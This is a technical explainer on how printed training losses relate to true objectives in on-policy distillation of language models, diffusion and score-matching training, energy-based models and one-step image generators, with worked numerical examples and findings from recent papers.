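The log-ratio acts as a penalty on each token. If the student gives a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the penalty is 1.61 and the update makes the token less likely. The stop-gradient matters because differentiating the log-ratio directly gives a gradient that averages to zero.

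The post illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, which the student treats as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalises the tokens that start the wrong line of thought but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the text before it.

### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

The exact KL divergence at one position is a sum over the whole vocabulary, $\sum_v \pi_\theta(v) \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{q(v)}$. The single-sample estimate is the log-ratio for the one token the student drew. The printed surrogate is the value the loss function returns.

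Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and the teacher gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The student improves from the top row of the table to the bottom. The last column is the expected loss in the logarithmic form from the first section, $\mathrm{sg}(r_t) \ln \pi_\theta(y_t)$.

| Student's probability of A | Exact KL | Log-ratio if A is drawn | Log-ratio if B is drawn | Printed loss, logarithmic form |
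|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.363 | −1.504 | +2.079 | +0.113 |
| 0.5 | 0.511 | −0.588 | +1.609 | −0.354 |
| 0.8 | 0.044 | −0.118 | +0.693 | −0.202 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact KL divergence falls from each row to the next. The single-sample estimate equals it on average but is very noisy. In the third row, its standard deviation is 0.324, about seven times the value it estimates. Averaging over 10,000 independent tokens would reduce the error to about 0.003, though neighbouring tokens in an answer are not independent. The logarithmic loss falls and then rises, so the perfect student has a higher loss than the one that picks A half the time.

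Thinking Machines Lab uses the importance ratio in its loss instead of the log-probability. The ratio is 1 at the first update on each batch, so the loss printed then is the average log-ratio, which is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. At that update, the surrogate has both a useful gradient and a correct value. If the software subtracts the batch mean from the advantages, the loss no longer estimates the KL divergence, because it is 0 at every first update.

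An engineer can therefore measure progress towards the teacher with the exact KL divergence or with the average log-ratio over many tokens. The printed surrogate loss measures progress only if it equals that average.

Some losses that look exact are approximations. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sums over only the student's 16 most likely tokens, though using the full vocabulary for one student gave closely matching results. The loss in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) is further from the exact value. The formula above is reverse KL, which weights the log-ratios by the student's probabilities. This paper uses forward KL, with the teacher's probabilities as weights, and caps each term of the sum at 0.05. For the student in the second row, the exact forward KL is $0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$. With the cap,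 it becomes $0.05 - 0.161 = -0.111$, which is lower than the 0 of a perfect student.

### Charging each token only for itself

The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole answers equals the sum of the per-token KL divergences, averaged over the student's own text. The gradient of that sum has two parts. With $\ell_t$ for the KL divergence at position $t$,

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \ell_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_s \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_s \mid c_s) \sum_{t>s} \ell_t\Big].$$

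The first part improves the student's agreement with the teacher at the positions the student reached. The second attributes to each token all the disagreement that follows it, because an early token affects which positions the student reaches later. Most implementations drop the second part. Thinking Machines Lab dropped it for simplicity and found that including later disagreement brought no improvement in practice.

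Suppose the first word of an answer leads to one of two routes, and the student and the teacher each choose either route half the time. The KL divergence over the rest of the answer is 0.1 on the first route and 2.0 on the second, so the expected total is 1.05. The shortcut doesn't change the student's probabilities for the first word, because they already match the teacher's. The full gradient makes the student more likely to take the first route. If the KL divergence after the first word stays fixed on each route, the total is lowest when the student takes the first route 87 percent of the time. The total is then 0.65, of which 0.31 is KL divergence on the first word, which was zero before.

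Training with the full gradient thus reaches a lower KL divergence, but partly because the model avoids difficult text. Ending an answer early can also avoid the loss on later tokens, and *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) lists length bias and high variance as drawbacks of counting that later loss. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived worst-case bounds on the variance. The bound grows with the square of the answer's length for the shortcut and with the fourth power for the full gradient, so doubling the length multiplies the first bound by 4 and the second by 16.

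Zhao and colleagues estimated the effect of the missing part at 20 checkpoints in each of three real training runs. In a coding run, the shortcut's update still pointed towards a lower total KL divergence at 19 checkpoints, so the shortcut looks harmless there. In two mathematics runs it did so at only 12 and 13, but those estimates were too noisy to settle whether the shortcut is harmless. When the update points the wrong way, the KL divergence can rise even though every update follows the shortcut's rule correctly, because that rule is not in general the gradient of any objective.

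### How the direction of KL changes entropy

On-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL, and its students tend to give less varied answers. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) separated the effect of the KL direction from the effect of training on text the student wrote.

For forward KL, they proved that once training reaches a point where the gradient is zero, the student's average entropy exactly equals the teacher's plus the remaining KL divergence. The proof considers multiplying all the student's logits (its raw outputs before they become probabilities) by a common factor. At such a point, this change cannot alter the loss to first order, which gives the relation. Pretraining is a special case in which the data serve as the teacher, so a converged model's entropy should equal its cross-entropy loss. Checkpoints of two open model families, OLMo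 2 and Pythia, matched this closely.

Reverse KL has no such guarantee. It heavily penalises the student for putting probability on tokens to which the teacher gives almost none, so the student usually concentrates on fewer tokens than the teacher. In a toy model with a 64-token vocabulary, the student instead spread its probability over more tokens than the teacher when the task was too hard for the student or the teacher's choices were very spread out.

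The main experiment trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, with three teachers, both KL directions, and text from either the student or the teacher. In all twelve runs, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Training on the student's own text rather than the teacher's raised entropy slightly, by a third to a half as much as the KL direction changed it. The low entropy therefore comes mainly from reverse KL. Each run used only one random seed, but the pattern held for every teacher.

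The choice also affects the accuracy measured during a run. When Zucchet and Linderman sampled answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, forward KL appeared to make the student less accurate than before training. At temperature 0.6, which favours likely tokens, all twelve students solved between 43.0 and 46.3 percent of a standard test, against 42.9 percent for the untrained student. A student with higher entropy is more likely to pick a wrong token somewhere in a long solution, and a lower temperature partly corrects this.

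### When the teacher is the student with a hint

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, typically a correct solution. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) gives three reasons for the method's popularity: it provides a signal at every token, needs no second model, and trains on text the student writes. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) lists about ten variants. A typical loss, used in *VASPO* (2026), holds the teacher's distribution constant with a stop-gradient and averages the per-token values over the answer.

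Even the best possible student may not bring this loss to zero. Suppose two equally good solutions begin with different words, and the hint contains one of the solutions, chosen at random. The teacher sees the hint and gives that solution's first word a probability of 1. Without the hint, the student can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, so the forward KL at that position stays at $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Like a pretraining loss, the value is correct up to an unknown constant.

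The teacher can also change during training. Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B on chemistry questions and found that entropy dropped sharply when the teacher was always the latest student, and also when they used reverse KL. A hint makes the teacher more certain, the student copies this certainty, and the next teacher is even more certain. The KL divergence compares only the current teacher and student, so it can stay small while both become more certain. Using a slow moving average of the student's weights as the teacher prevented the drop.

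Their default loss was a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two. It cannot exceed 0.693, so its values are not comparable with those of a KL divergence. A paper may also misname its loss. They found a published self-distillation method that is described as using reverse KL but uses forward KL in its code.

### When KL falls and accuracy does not rise

Thinking Machines Lab plots reverse KL next to results on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. In one experiment, the teacher was made by training the student's base model with reinforcement learning. Reverse KL fell almost to zero and the student matched the teacher's AIME result in under 10 updates, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", arguing that a low value always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability.

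Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with teachers of this kind. The students' loss fell by at least 96 percent, and the students closed 71 and 77 percent of the accuracy gap to the teacher. With five larger teachers, the loss fell by 30 to 65 percent before it levelled off or rose again, and the students closed only 13 to 48 percent of the gap. Students whose loss fell by a larger percentage generally closed more of the gap. But the raw loss values were not comparable between teachers. One student gained 0.75 percentage points in accuracy with a lowest loss of 0.081, while another gained 22.8 points with a lowest loss of 0.092.

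Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained a student only on problems it often failed. The KL divergence between student and teacher kept falling, but accuracy dropped in all eight configurations they counted. With the same code, a weaker student's accuracy rose from 43.6 to 48.2 percent on easier problems. Their explanation is that once the student's text contains an error, the teacher's probabilities reflect how to continue from that error, so the student can match the teacher more closely without correcting it.

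The decline in all eight configurations is weaker evidence of a real decline than it seems. Five of the configurations used the same student and the same 30 AIME problems, so they are not independent. The student's score also varied without any training, at 46.7, 40.0 and 40.0 percent in three evaluations. The experiment does show fairly clearly that scores did not improve as KL fell.

*Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic failure. In all three student–teacher pairs, the student suddenly began to repeat itself. Within about 30 updates, nearly all answers ran into the length limit and accuracy collapsed. The average log-ratio fell at the same time, so the KL estimate seemed to improve. This happened because once a text is repeating itself, the teacher also assigns high probability to more repetition. Fu and colleagues saw the same agreement between student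 and teacher inside repetition loops. The claim that reverse KL is unhackable therefore fails for the per-token version, which compares the models only on text that the student has already generated.

### A misleading average

Repetition lowers the average KL divergence per token because it adds many tokens on which the student and teacher agree. Suppose a 100-token answer has 10 hard tokens with a KL divergence of 1.0 each and 90 easy ones with 0.01 each. The sum is 10.9 and the mean is 0.109. If the student adds 200 easy tokens, the sum rises to 12.9 but the mean falls to 0.043. The mean appears to improve by 60 percent, although the student agrees with the teacher no better on any token.

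The sum can mislead in the opposite direction. An answer of 50 tokens with 5 hard ones has a sum of 5.45 and a mean of 0.109. That sum is half that of a 100-token answer with the same mean, only because the answer is shorter. Engineers need the sum, the mean and the length.

Averaging over several answers causes a related problem, because the average per answer and the average over all tokens can move in opposite directions. Suppose two answers of 100 tokens each have average entropies of 0.2 and 0.6. Later these fall to 0.15 and 0.55, but the second answer grows to 300 tokens. The average per answer falls from 0.40 to 0.35, while the average over all tokens rises from 0.40 to 0.45. Zucchet and Linderman logged both averages for this reason.

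### Faults that the KL curve can reveal

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a catalogue of failures in small-budget runs, describes three patterns in distillation.

If the KL divergence stays flat from the first step and the student never improves, the two models may use different tokenizers. The teacher then assigns probabilities to token IDs that stand for different text in the student's vocabulary. Verma advises comparing the tokenizer files before the run and distilling only within one model family. Even then, special tokens such as end-of-text markers may not match. Fu and colleagues used a teacher built from the same model as the student, and excluding the mismatched special tokens raised average accuracy from 36.4 to 40.7 percent.

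If the KL divergence oscillates over about the first 50 steps, the cause may be noise in the teacher's probabilities from compressing the teacher to 4-bit numbers. Comparing these probabilities with the uncompressed teacher's on about 100 prompts would show the noise.

The third pattern is a KL divergence that falls and then stays flat for about 100 steps. Verma recommends stopping there, since further training can make answers less varied and reduce held-out quality. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that a plateau means learning has stalled, but not that the student has caught up with the teacher.

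### What to log

The following measurements distinguish these cases. The fixed answers should include some written by the teacher and some written by the student before training, so that they also cover the student's typical mistakes.

| Quantity | Text | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL, as a sum per answer and a mean per token | Fixed prompts with fixed answers | Only the models can change, so a fall means closer agreement |
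| Exact KL, in the same two forms | Fresh student answers to the same prompts | Agreement on the text that the student now writes |
| Length, share of answers cut off, share with heavy repetition | Fresh answers | Whether the KL values changed because the text did |
| Entropy, per answer and over all tokens | Both sets | Whether the student's choices are narrowing |
| Task accuracy | Held-out evaluation with fixed sampling settings | Whether imitation helps with the task |

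To detect repetition, Luo and colleagues compress the last 10,000 characters of an answer with a standard file-compression program and flag the answer if they shrink more than tenfold. In self-distillation, the teacher for the first two rows should be a frozen copy, because otherwise the KL divergence also changes whenever the teacher does.

If KL falls on fresh answers but not on fixed ones, the student has probably moved to text where it can easily agree with the teacher, and the length and repetition figures should show how. If KL falls on both but accuracy does not rise, the student is imitating the teacher more closely without getting better at the task, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

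## What the loss shows in score matching and diffusion training

Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates the direction in which the image becomes more probable. That direction is the score, the gradient of the log-density with respect to the image. Nobody knows the true score of real images, so nobody can compute how far off the network's estimate is.

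Training still works because the part of the error that the software can't compute doesn't depend on the network. The printed loss equals the true objective plus an unknown constant, much like a pretraining loss. But in diffusion training, the constant differs at every noise level and can be far larger than the part of the loss the network could still reduce.

### Matching a score that nobody knows

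*Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching* (Hyvärinen, 2005) introduced score matching for models with density $q(x)/Z$, where $q$ is easy to compute but $Z$ is an unknown integral over all possible data. Taking the logarithm of the density turns $Z$ into a separate term, and differentiating with respect to $x$ removes that term. The result is the model's score, $\psi$, which can therefore be computed without $Z$.

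The true objective is half the average squared distance between $\psi$ and the score of the data, $\psi_d$. In one dimension, expanding the square gives

$$\tfrac12 \mathbb{E}\big[(\psi - \psi_d)^2\big] = \tfrac12 \mathbb{E}[\psi^2] - \mathbb{E}[\psi\, \psi_d] + \tfrac12 \mathbb{E}[\psi_d^2].$$

The last term contains only the data, so it is the same for every model. The middle term seems to need the unknown score. But $\psi_d = p'/p$, where $p$ is the density of the data, so integration by parts gives

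$$\mathbb{E}[\psi\, \psi_d] = \int \psi\, p'\, dx = -\int \psi'\, p\, dx = -\mathbb{E}[\psi'],$$

as long as $p\,\psi$ vanishes at infinity. The objective is therefore $\mathbb{E}[\psi' + \tfrac12 \psi^2]$ plus a constant, and the software can estimate this expectation by averaging over the data. With more dimensions, it sums the same expression over all coordinates.

Suppose the data are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is normal with mean 0 and variance $v$. The model's score is $-x/v$, and the expected loss without the constant is $-1/v + 1/(2v^2)$.

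| Model variance $v$ | Printed loss | True objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.000 | 4.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 | −0.500 | 0.000 |
| 2 | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| 4 | −0.219 | 0.281 |

The two columns always differ by 0.5, so the loss ranks the models correctly. But a poor model has a loss of 0, and the perfect model has a negative loss. The difference between the columns also depends on the units. Recording the same data in units ten times as large reduces the variance to 0.01 and the perfect model's loss to −50.

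### Learning the score by removing noise

Hyvärinen's form requires a derivative for every coordinate of the score, which takes a lot of computation for images with thousands of pixels. In 2011 Pascal Vincent showed that a network can learn the score by removing noise instead, and diffusion models use this version. The software takes a data point $x$, draws standard normal noise $\varepsilon$, and gives the network $y = x + s\varepsilon$, where $s$ is the noise level. The network predicts $\varepsilon$, and the loss is the squared error of the prediction.

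Many combinations of data and noise lead to the same $y$, so even a perfect network can only predict their average, $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid y]$. This average equals $-s$ times the score of the noisy data. *From Atoms to Entropy* (2026) shows how to split such a loss by adding and subtracting the best prediction inside the square. The cross term averages to zero, which for a noise prediction $\hat\varepsilon$ leaves

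$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\varepsilon - \varepsilon)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\varepsilon - \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid y])^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\varepsilon - \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid y])^2\big].$$

The first term is the optimal loss, which no network can go below. The second is the gap between the network's prediction and the best possible one.

For normal data of variance 1, the best prediction of the noise is $s\,y/(1+s^2)$ and the optimal loss is $1/(1+s^2)$, which is 0.990 at $s = 0.1$, 0.5 at $s = 1$ and 0.0099 at $s = 10$. The loss falls as $s$ grows because $y$ becomes mostly noise, which makes the noise easier to predict. When $s$ is small, $y$ is almost the original data point and contains little information about the noise.

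A model with a loss of 0.995 at $s = 0.1$ is therefore 0.0049 above the optimum for that $s$, whereas one with a loss of 0.55 at $s = 1$ is 0.05 above its optimum, so the model with the higher loss is closer to the best possible noise predictor.

### Why different models' losses are not comparable

A network can also predict the clean data or the score, and the software can convert any of these predictions into the others. Conversion rescales the squared error of the noise, dividing it by $s^2$ to give the squared error of the score and multiplying it by $s^2$ to give the squared error of the clean data.

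| Noise level | Noise-prediction loss | Optimal loss | Gap, noise | Gap, score | Gap, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.0049 | 0.49 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The order reverses if we measure the error of the score, and the model at $s = 0.1$ is almost ten times further from perfect. Which model is better therefore depends on the chosen quantity. The relative gap doesn't, because the conversion multiplies the loss and its optimum by the same factor. The first model is 0.5 percent above the optimum and the second is 10 percent above it, whatever the network predicts.

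The prediction can also be useless when the loss is small. At $s = 10$, a noise error of 0.02 corresponds to a clean-data error of 2, whereas always predicting 0, the mean of the data, would give an error of only 1.

Training methods also differ in how they weight the loss at each noise level. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) converts several common methods to clean-data prediction to compare them. By its formulas, the weight at noise level 1 is 1 for DDPM, an early diffusion model, and 4 for flow matching, in which the network predicts the difference between noise and data. For EDM, a later design, the weight is 2 if the data have variance 1. The same clean-data error of 0.55 is therefore logged as 0.55 for DDPM, 2.20 for flow matching and 1.10 for EDM.

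The optimal loss also depends on the data. Many image generators work on compressed versions of images, and each compression method produces a different dataset. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) found that diffusion loss does not reliably predict image quality across compression methods. It measured quality by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares statistics of the features an image-recognition network extracts from generated and real images, with lower values being better.

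### What the average over noise levels hides

The printed loss usually averages over randomly drawn noise levels. Suppose a model has noise errors of 0.995, 0.55 and 0.02 at the three levels of the Gaussian example. Its average is 0.522, and the best possible average is 0.5. If the errors become 0.995, 0.56 and 0.01, the average stays the same, although the clean-data error at the highest level has halved. In a batch of 512 examples, the random choice of levels by itself also moves the average by about ±0.018, almost as much as the 0.022 gap between the model's average and the best possible one.

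Real losses are just as uneven across noise levels. Xu and colleagues measured the clean-data loss of a DDPM model at four noise levels on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The loss was 0.230 at the highest noise level and 0.0026 at the lowest. Halving the loss at the lowest level would reduce the unweighted average of the four by only 0.3 percent.

*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026) compared seven optimisers, each tuned by the same procedure and used to train the same network on 64-by-64-pixel photographs of faces. The denoising loss differed by only 1.8 percent between the best and the worst, but FID ranged from 6.3 to 15.3. The optimiser with the lowest loss came fourth on FID, and the one with the third-lowest loss came last.

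The unknown constant can't explain this disagreement, because it was the same for all seven and so doesn't affect their ranking. A more likely reason is that the average does not weight the noise levels by their effect on the finished image. FID also has problems. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) added small random errors to a network's estimated score and found large, erratic changes in FID.

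### Estimating the optimal loss

Xu and colleagues dealt with the constant by estimating it. For clean-data prediction, the optimal loss at a given noise level is

$$J^* = \mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[x \mid y]\big\|^2,$$

the average squared length of the data minus the average squared length of the best denoised version. In the Gaussian example this is $1 - 1/(1+s^2) = s^2/(1+s^2)$, and dividing by $s^2$ gives the optimal noise-prediction loss from above.

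Computing the first term takes one pass through the dataset. The second requires the best denoised version of each noisy image $y$, which for a fixed training set is a weighted average of all training images. An image $x$ has the weight $\exp(-\|y-x\|^2/2s^2)$, so images close to $y$ count most. The calculation needs no neural network, but comparing every noisy image with every training image takes too long for large datasets.

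Random subsets of the training set are cheaper but can give very wrong answers. At a difficult intermediate noise level on CIFAR-10, where the full calculation provided the correct value, Xu and colleagues compared several estimators:

- If they drew the subset independently of the noisy image, it usually lacked the original image, which matters most. The estimate was off by 572 percent.
- If they made the noisy image from an image in the subset, the original was always there but counted for too much. Denoising then looked too easy, and the estimated optimal loss was 55 percent too low.
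- Their own estimator keeps the original in the subset but divides its weight by a constant, about four times the ratio of the dataset's size to the subset's. The error fell to 4 percent.

A nearest-neighbour search was slightly more accurate, at 3 percent, but took 67 minutes instead of 12. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the new estimator took about a day on 2,400 processor cores.

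### What the gap shows at each noise level

On all the datasets tested, the optimal clean-data loss was close to zero at low noise levels, rose quickly beyond a critical level, and levelled off at the variance of the data. Most of the models had a large gap between their loss and the optimum at intermediate noise levels. Those that predicted noise also had large errors at high noise levels, as in the Gaussian example at $s = 10$. *Elucidating Representation Degradation Problem in Diffusion Model Training* (2026) also found a large gap at high noise levels for noise prediction. Training separate networks for separate ranges of noise narrowed the gaps, so part of the problem seems to be that one network has to handle every level.

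A smaller gap did not always mean better images. Xu and colleagues compared four models that fitted well at high noise levels. The models with larger gaps around the critical noise level had better FID. A smaller gap went with better FID only at lower noise levels. A network apparently has to give up accuracy at some noise levels to gain it at others, and the total loss doesn't show whether that trade improves the images.

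They used these results to design a new training schedule. It weights each noise level by the inverse of its optimal loss, up to a cap, and adds extra weight below the critical level. It also draws a noise level more often when its weighted gap is large. The table shows FID before and after the change.

| Model and dataset | Original schedule | New schedule |
|---|---|---|
| EDM, CIFAR-10 | 1.98 | 1.94 |
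| EDM, ImageNet at 64 pixels | 2.44 | 2.25 |
| Flow matching, CIFAR-10 | 2.24 | 2.03 |
| Flow matching, ImageNet at 64 pixels | 3.06 | 2.29 |
| LightningDiT, ImageNet at 256 pixels | 1.42 | 1.30 |

The flow-matching gains are substantial, but the first gain, 0.04, is too small to mean much, since each figure comes from the checkpoint with the lowest FID in its run. The 1.42 for LightningDiT comes from Xu and colleagues' own rerun, and the published figure is 1.35. They also showed 19 people 24 pairs of images from the two LightningDiT models, and the participants preferred the new schedule's image in 55 percent of cases. The results suggest that the gap at each noise level helps in planning a run. But the extra weight below the critical level came from comparing gaps with FID, so the gains are not due to the optimal loss alone.

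### Scaling laws for diffusion models

Researchers fit power laws to diffusion loss, as they do to pretraining loss. But a plain power law eventually approaches zero, and a diffusion loss can't fall below its optimum, which is above zero. Xu and colleagues therefore fitted the power law to the gap between the loss and its optimum, using models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so the correlation on those axes measures how closely the best results follow a power law. At a high noise level, subtracting the optimal loss raised this correlation from 0.82 to 0.94. An extra adjustable number does not explain the better fit, because the optimal loss was estimated from the dataset and not from the curve. At low noise levels the subtraction made little difference, because the optimal loss there is small compared with the actual loss.

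For the total loss on 64-pixel ImageNet, the correlation was 0.992 and the fitted law was

$$J(F) = 0.3675\, F^{-0.014} + 0.015,$$

where $F$ is the amount of computation. On 512-pixel ImageNet, the exponent was the same. It implies that ten times as much computation shrinks the gap by only about 3 percent.

### What a zero gap would mean

The estimated optimum is the lowest possible loss on the training set, and a network can reach it only by memorising that set. Suppose the training set is two points, −1 and 1, drawn from the normal distribution in the earlier example. At $s = 0.1$, every noisy training point lies close to one of these two points. A network that always returns the nearer one recovers the noise almost perfectly, so its training loss is nearly 0. Its loss on fresh data from the same distribution is about 40, while the best possible loss is 0.990.

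The estimated optimum is therefore a poor guide to the best loss on fresh images, especially at low noise levels. Xu and colleagues say they don't want models to reach the optimum, and they suggest evaluating generalisation by comparing the loss on a test set with it. But if engineers estimate the optimum from the test images, they get the loss of a network that has memorised those images.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 29,000 to 240 million parameters for a very long time on small photographs of faces, in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*. As the networks got larger, the loss on the training images kept falling, even when measured with fresh noise. The loss on new images fell, rose to a peak, then settled above its earlier minimum. The largest networks had nearly learned the score of the training set, which has zero error under the training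 loss but is the wrong target. When the researchers stopped each run at its lowest loss on new images, larger networks did better again.

The loss on held-out images is therefore the more useful number. It still includes an unknown constant, but this doesn't change during a run if the images, noise levels and loss weights stay the same. A rise then means the network's score is moving away from the true one.

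Memorisation can also be measured in the generated images. Xu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, one with the standard flow-matching schedule and one with their own. They counted a generated image as memorised if it was at least three times as close to one training image as to any other. The share of memorised images rose from zero after 2,000 passes through the data to 2.2 percent after 4,000 with the standard schedule, and stayed at zero with theirs.

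FID may not detect overfitting. *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026) trained a diffusion model on plankton images, and the validation loss reached a minimum and then rose while FID kept improving. The paper attributes this to the training and validation images being very similar. If so, a model that copied its training images could still have a good FID.

### Energy-based models

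Hyvärinen developed score matching for models with an unknown normalising constant, but researchers also train such models by maximum likelihood. An energy-based model assigns each data point an energy $E(x)$, and its density is $e^{-E(x)}/Z$. The true objective is the average of $E(x) + \ln Z$ over the data. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (2021) explains that the software can't compute this value but can estimate its gradient by sampling from the model:

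$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\nabla_\theta E(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\nabla_\theta E(x)].$$

The usual surrogate loss is the average energy of the data minus the average energy of the model's samples, with the samples held constant. Its gradient lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of the samples. Its value doesn't include $\ln Z$, so it differs from the true objective by an amount that changes with the parameters.

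The normal distribution shows the effect. With data of variance 1 and the energy $x^2/(2v)$, the expected printed loss is $1/(2v) - 1/2$.

| Model variance $v$ | Printed loss | True objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.500 | 2.226 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.572 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 1.419 |
| 2 | −0.250 | 1.516 |
| 4 | −0.375 | 1.737 |

Training moves $v$ towards 1 from either side. The printed loss falls to 0 if the model starts too narrow and rises to 0 if it starts too wide. The second-worst model has the lowest loss in the table. This puts the loss in the third grade, where the value measures something other than progress.

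A model can have a loss of 0 without fitting the data. For example, if the data take only the values −1 and 1, their variance is 1, so the bell-shaped model with $v = 1$ has a loss of 0. The sampler can also make the loss misleading. It usually produces samples by moving points in many small random steps. If it starts from real data and takes only a few steps, the samples stay near the data and have almost the same energy, so the loss is close to 0 however bad the model is. *Energy-Based Modelling for Discrete and Mixed Data via Heat Equations* (2024) notes that short runs bias the gradient, while long runs require a lot of computation.

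Geoffrey Hinton warned about a similar problem with reconstruction error in his 2010 guide to restricted Boltzmann machines, an early kind of energy-based model. Reconstruction error measures how closely the model reproduces a data point after a short sampling run, and it can be small because the sampler hardly moves. To detect overfitting, Hinton recommended comparing the average free energy (the energy after summing over the model's hidden units) of training data and held-out data. Free energy leaves out $\ln Z$, but this term is the same for both datasets, so the difference between the averages equals the difference in average log-likelihood, up to sign. A growing difference indicates overfitting, though it doesn't show how good the model is overall.

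Some newer methods train without sampling from the model. The 2024 paper uses energy discrepancy, which contrasts real data with perturbed copies instead. Score matching also needs no samples from the model, and its loss differs from the true objective only by a constant.

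## What the loss shows when training one-step image generators

A diffusion model needs dozens or hundreds of network passes to make one image. A one-step generator turns random noise into an image in a single pass, which is fast enough for interactive use. Most of the methods below have no correct image to compare each output with, so they work out a direction in which each generated image should move and build a loss whose gradient is that direction. The printed loss is the squared size of the proposed movement, which can differ greatly from how far the image still has to move.

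### A loss built from a movement

Let $x$ be a generated image and $g$ any vector of the same shape. The loss

$$L = \tfrac12 \,\lVert x - \mathrm{sg}(x - g) \rVert^2$$

compares $x$ with a frozen target that differs from it by exactly $g$. In the forward pass its value is $\tfrac12 \lVert g \rVert^2$. In the backward pass the target counts as a constant, so the derivative with respect to $x$ is $x - (x - g) = g$. The chain rule carries this on to the generator's parameters, and gradient descent moves the image towards $x - g$.

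With $x = 3$ and $g = 0.5$, the target is 2.5, the loss is 0.125 and the slope is 0.5. If a sign error makes $g = -0.5$, the loss is still 0.125, but training pushes the image the wrong way.

If $g$ is the gradient of a true objective, the printed loss measures how steep that objective is at the current images. Steepness alone doesn't determine how far the objective is from its optimum.

### DreamFusion

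DreamFusion, which researchers at Google and Berkeley published in 2022, makes 3D objects from text descriptions using a diffusion model that can only produce flat images. This method is called score distillation. It renders the object from a random angle, adds noise $\varepsilon$ to the image, and uses the diffusion model to predict that noise as $\hat\varepsilon$. It then adjusts the object's parameters using $g = \hat\varepsilon - \varepsilon$, multiplied by a weight that depends on the noise level.

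Suppose an image is a single number $x$, realistic images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise level is 1. The best prediction of the noise is half the noisy value, so without the weight

$$g = \frac{x + \varepsilon}{2} - \varepsilon = \frac{x - \varepsilon}{2}.$$

Averaged over the noise, this is $x/2$, which pulls the image towards 0. The average printed loss is $(x^2 + 1)/8$, so even the most probable image, $x = 0$, has an average loss of 0.125. Single loss values are even less informative. The image $x = 1$ has a loss of 0 if the noise is 1, while $x = 0$ has a loss of 0.5 if the noise is 2.

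Moving towards the most probable image is acceptable for a single 3D object, but a generator trained this way would produce that image every time.

### Distribution matching distillation

*One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with points in two dimensions. When the points followed only the score of the real distribution, they all collapsed onto its nearest peak. The paper's method, DMD, adds a second score that spreads the images out.

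The true objective is the KL divergence from the generator's distribution to that of real images, the average of $\ln p_{\text{fake}}(x) - \ln p_{\text{real}}(x)$ over generated images. Moving an image changes these two terms at rates given by their scores. The density $p_{\text{fake}}$ also changes when the generator does, but that contribution averages to zero because probabilities always sum to 1. The movement is therefore

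$$g = s_{\text{fake}}(x) - s_{\text{real}}(x).$$

The teacher, a frozen diffusion model, provides the score of real images. A second diffusion model, which we can call the tracking network, learns the score of the generator's images during training. One training step works as follows:

1. The generator turns random noise into a batch of images.
2. The software adds noise of a random level to the images, so that the generated and real distributions overlap and both scores are well defined.
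3. The teacher and the tracking network each estimate the clean images.
4. The software subtracts the teacher's estimate from the tracking network's, rescales the difference, and uses the result as $g$ in the loss above.
5. The tracking network takes an ordinary denoising step on the generator's images.

When Yin and colleagues applied DMD to Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, the time per image fell from 2,590 to 90 milliseconds.

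### Equal KL divergences with very different losses

Let the generator's distribution be normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the target normal with mean 0 and the same $s$. This example leaves out the added noise and the rescaling for now. The generator's score is $-(x-m)/s^2$ and the target's is $-x/s^2$, so $g = m/s^2$ for every image. The KL divergence is $m^2/(2s^2)$ and the printed loss is $m^2/(2s^4)$.

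The loss is 50 when $m = s = 0.1$ and 0.005 when $m = s = 10$. The KL divergence is 0.5 in both cases, and the two cases could be the same images with pixel values in different units.

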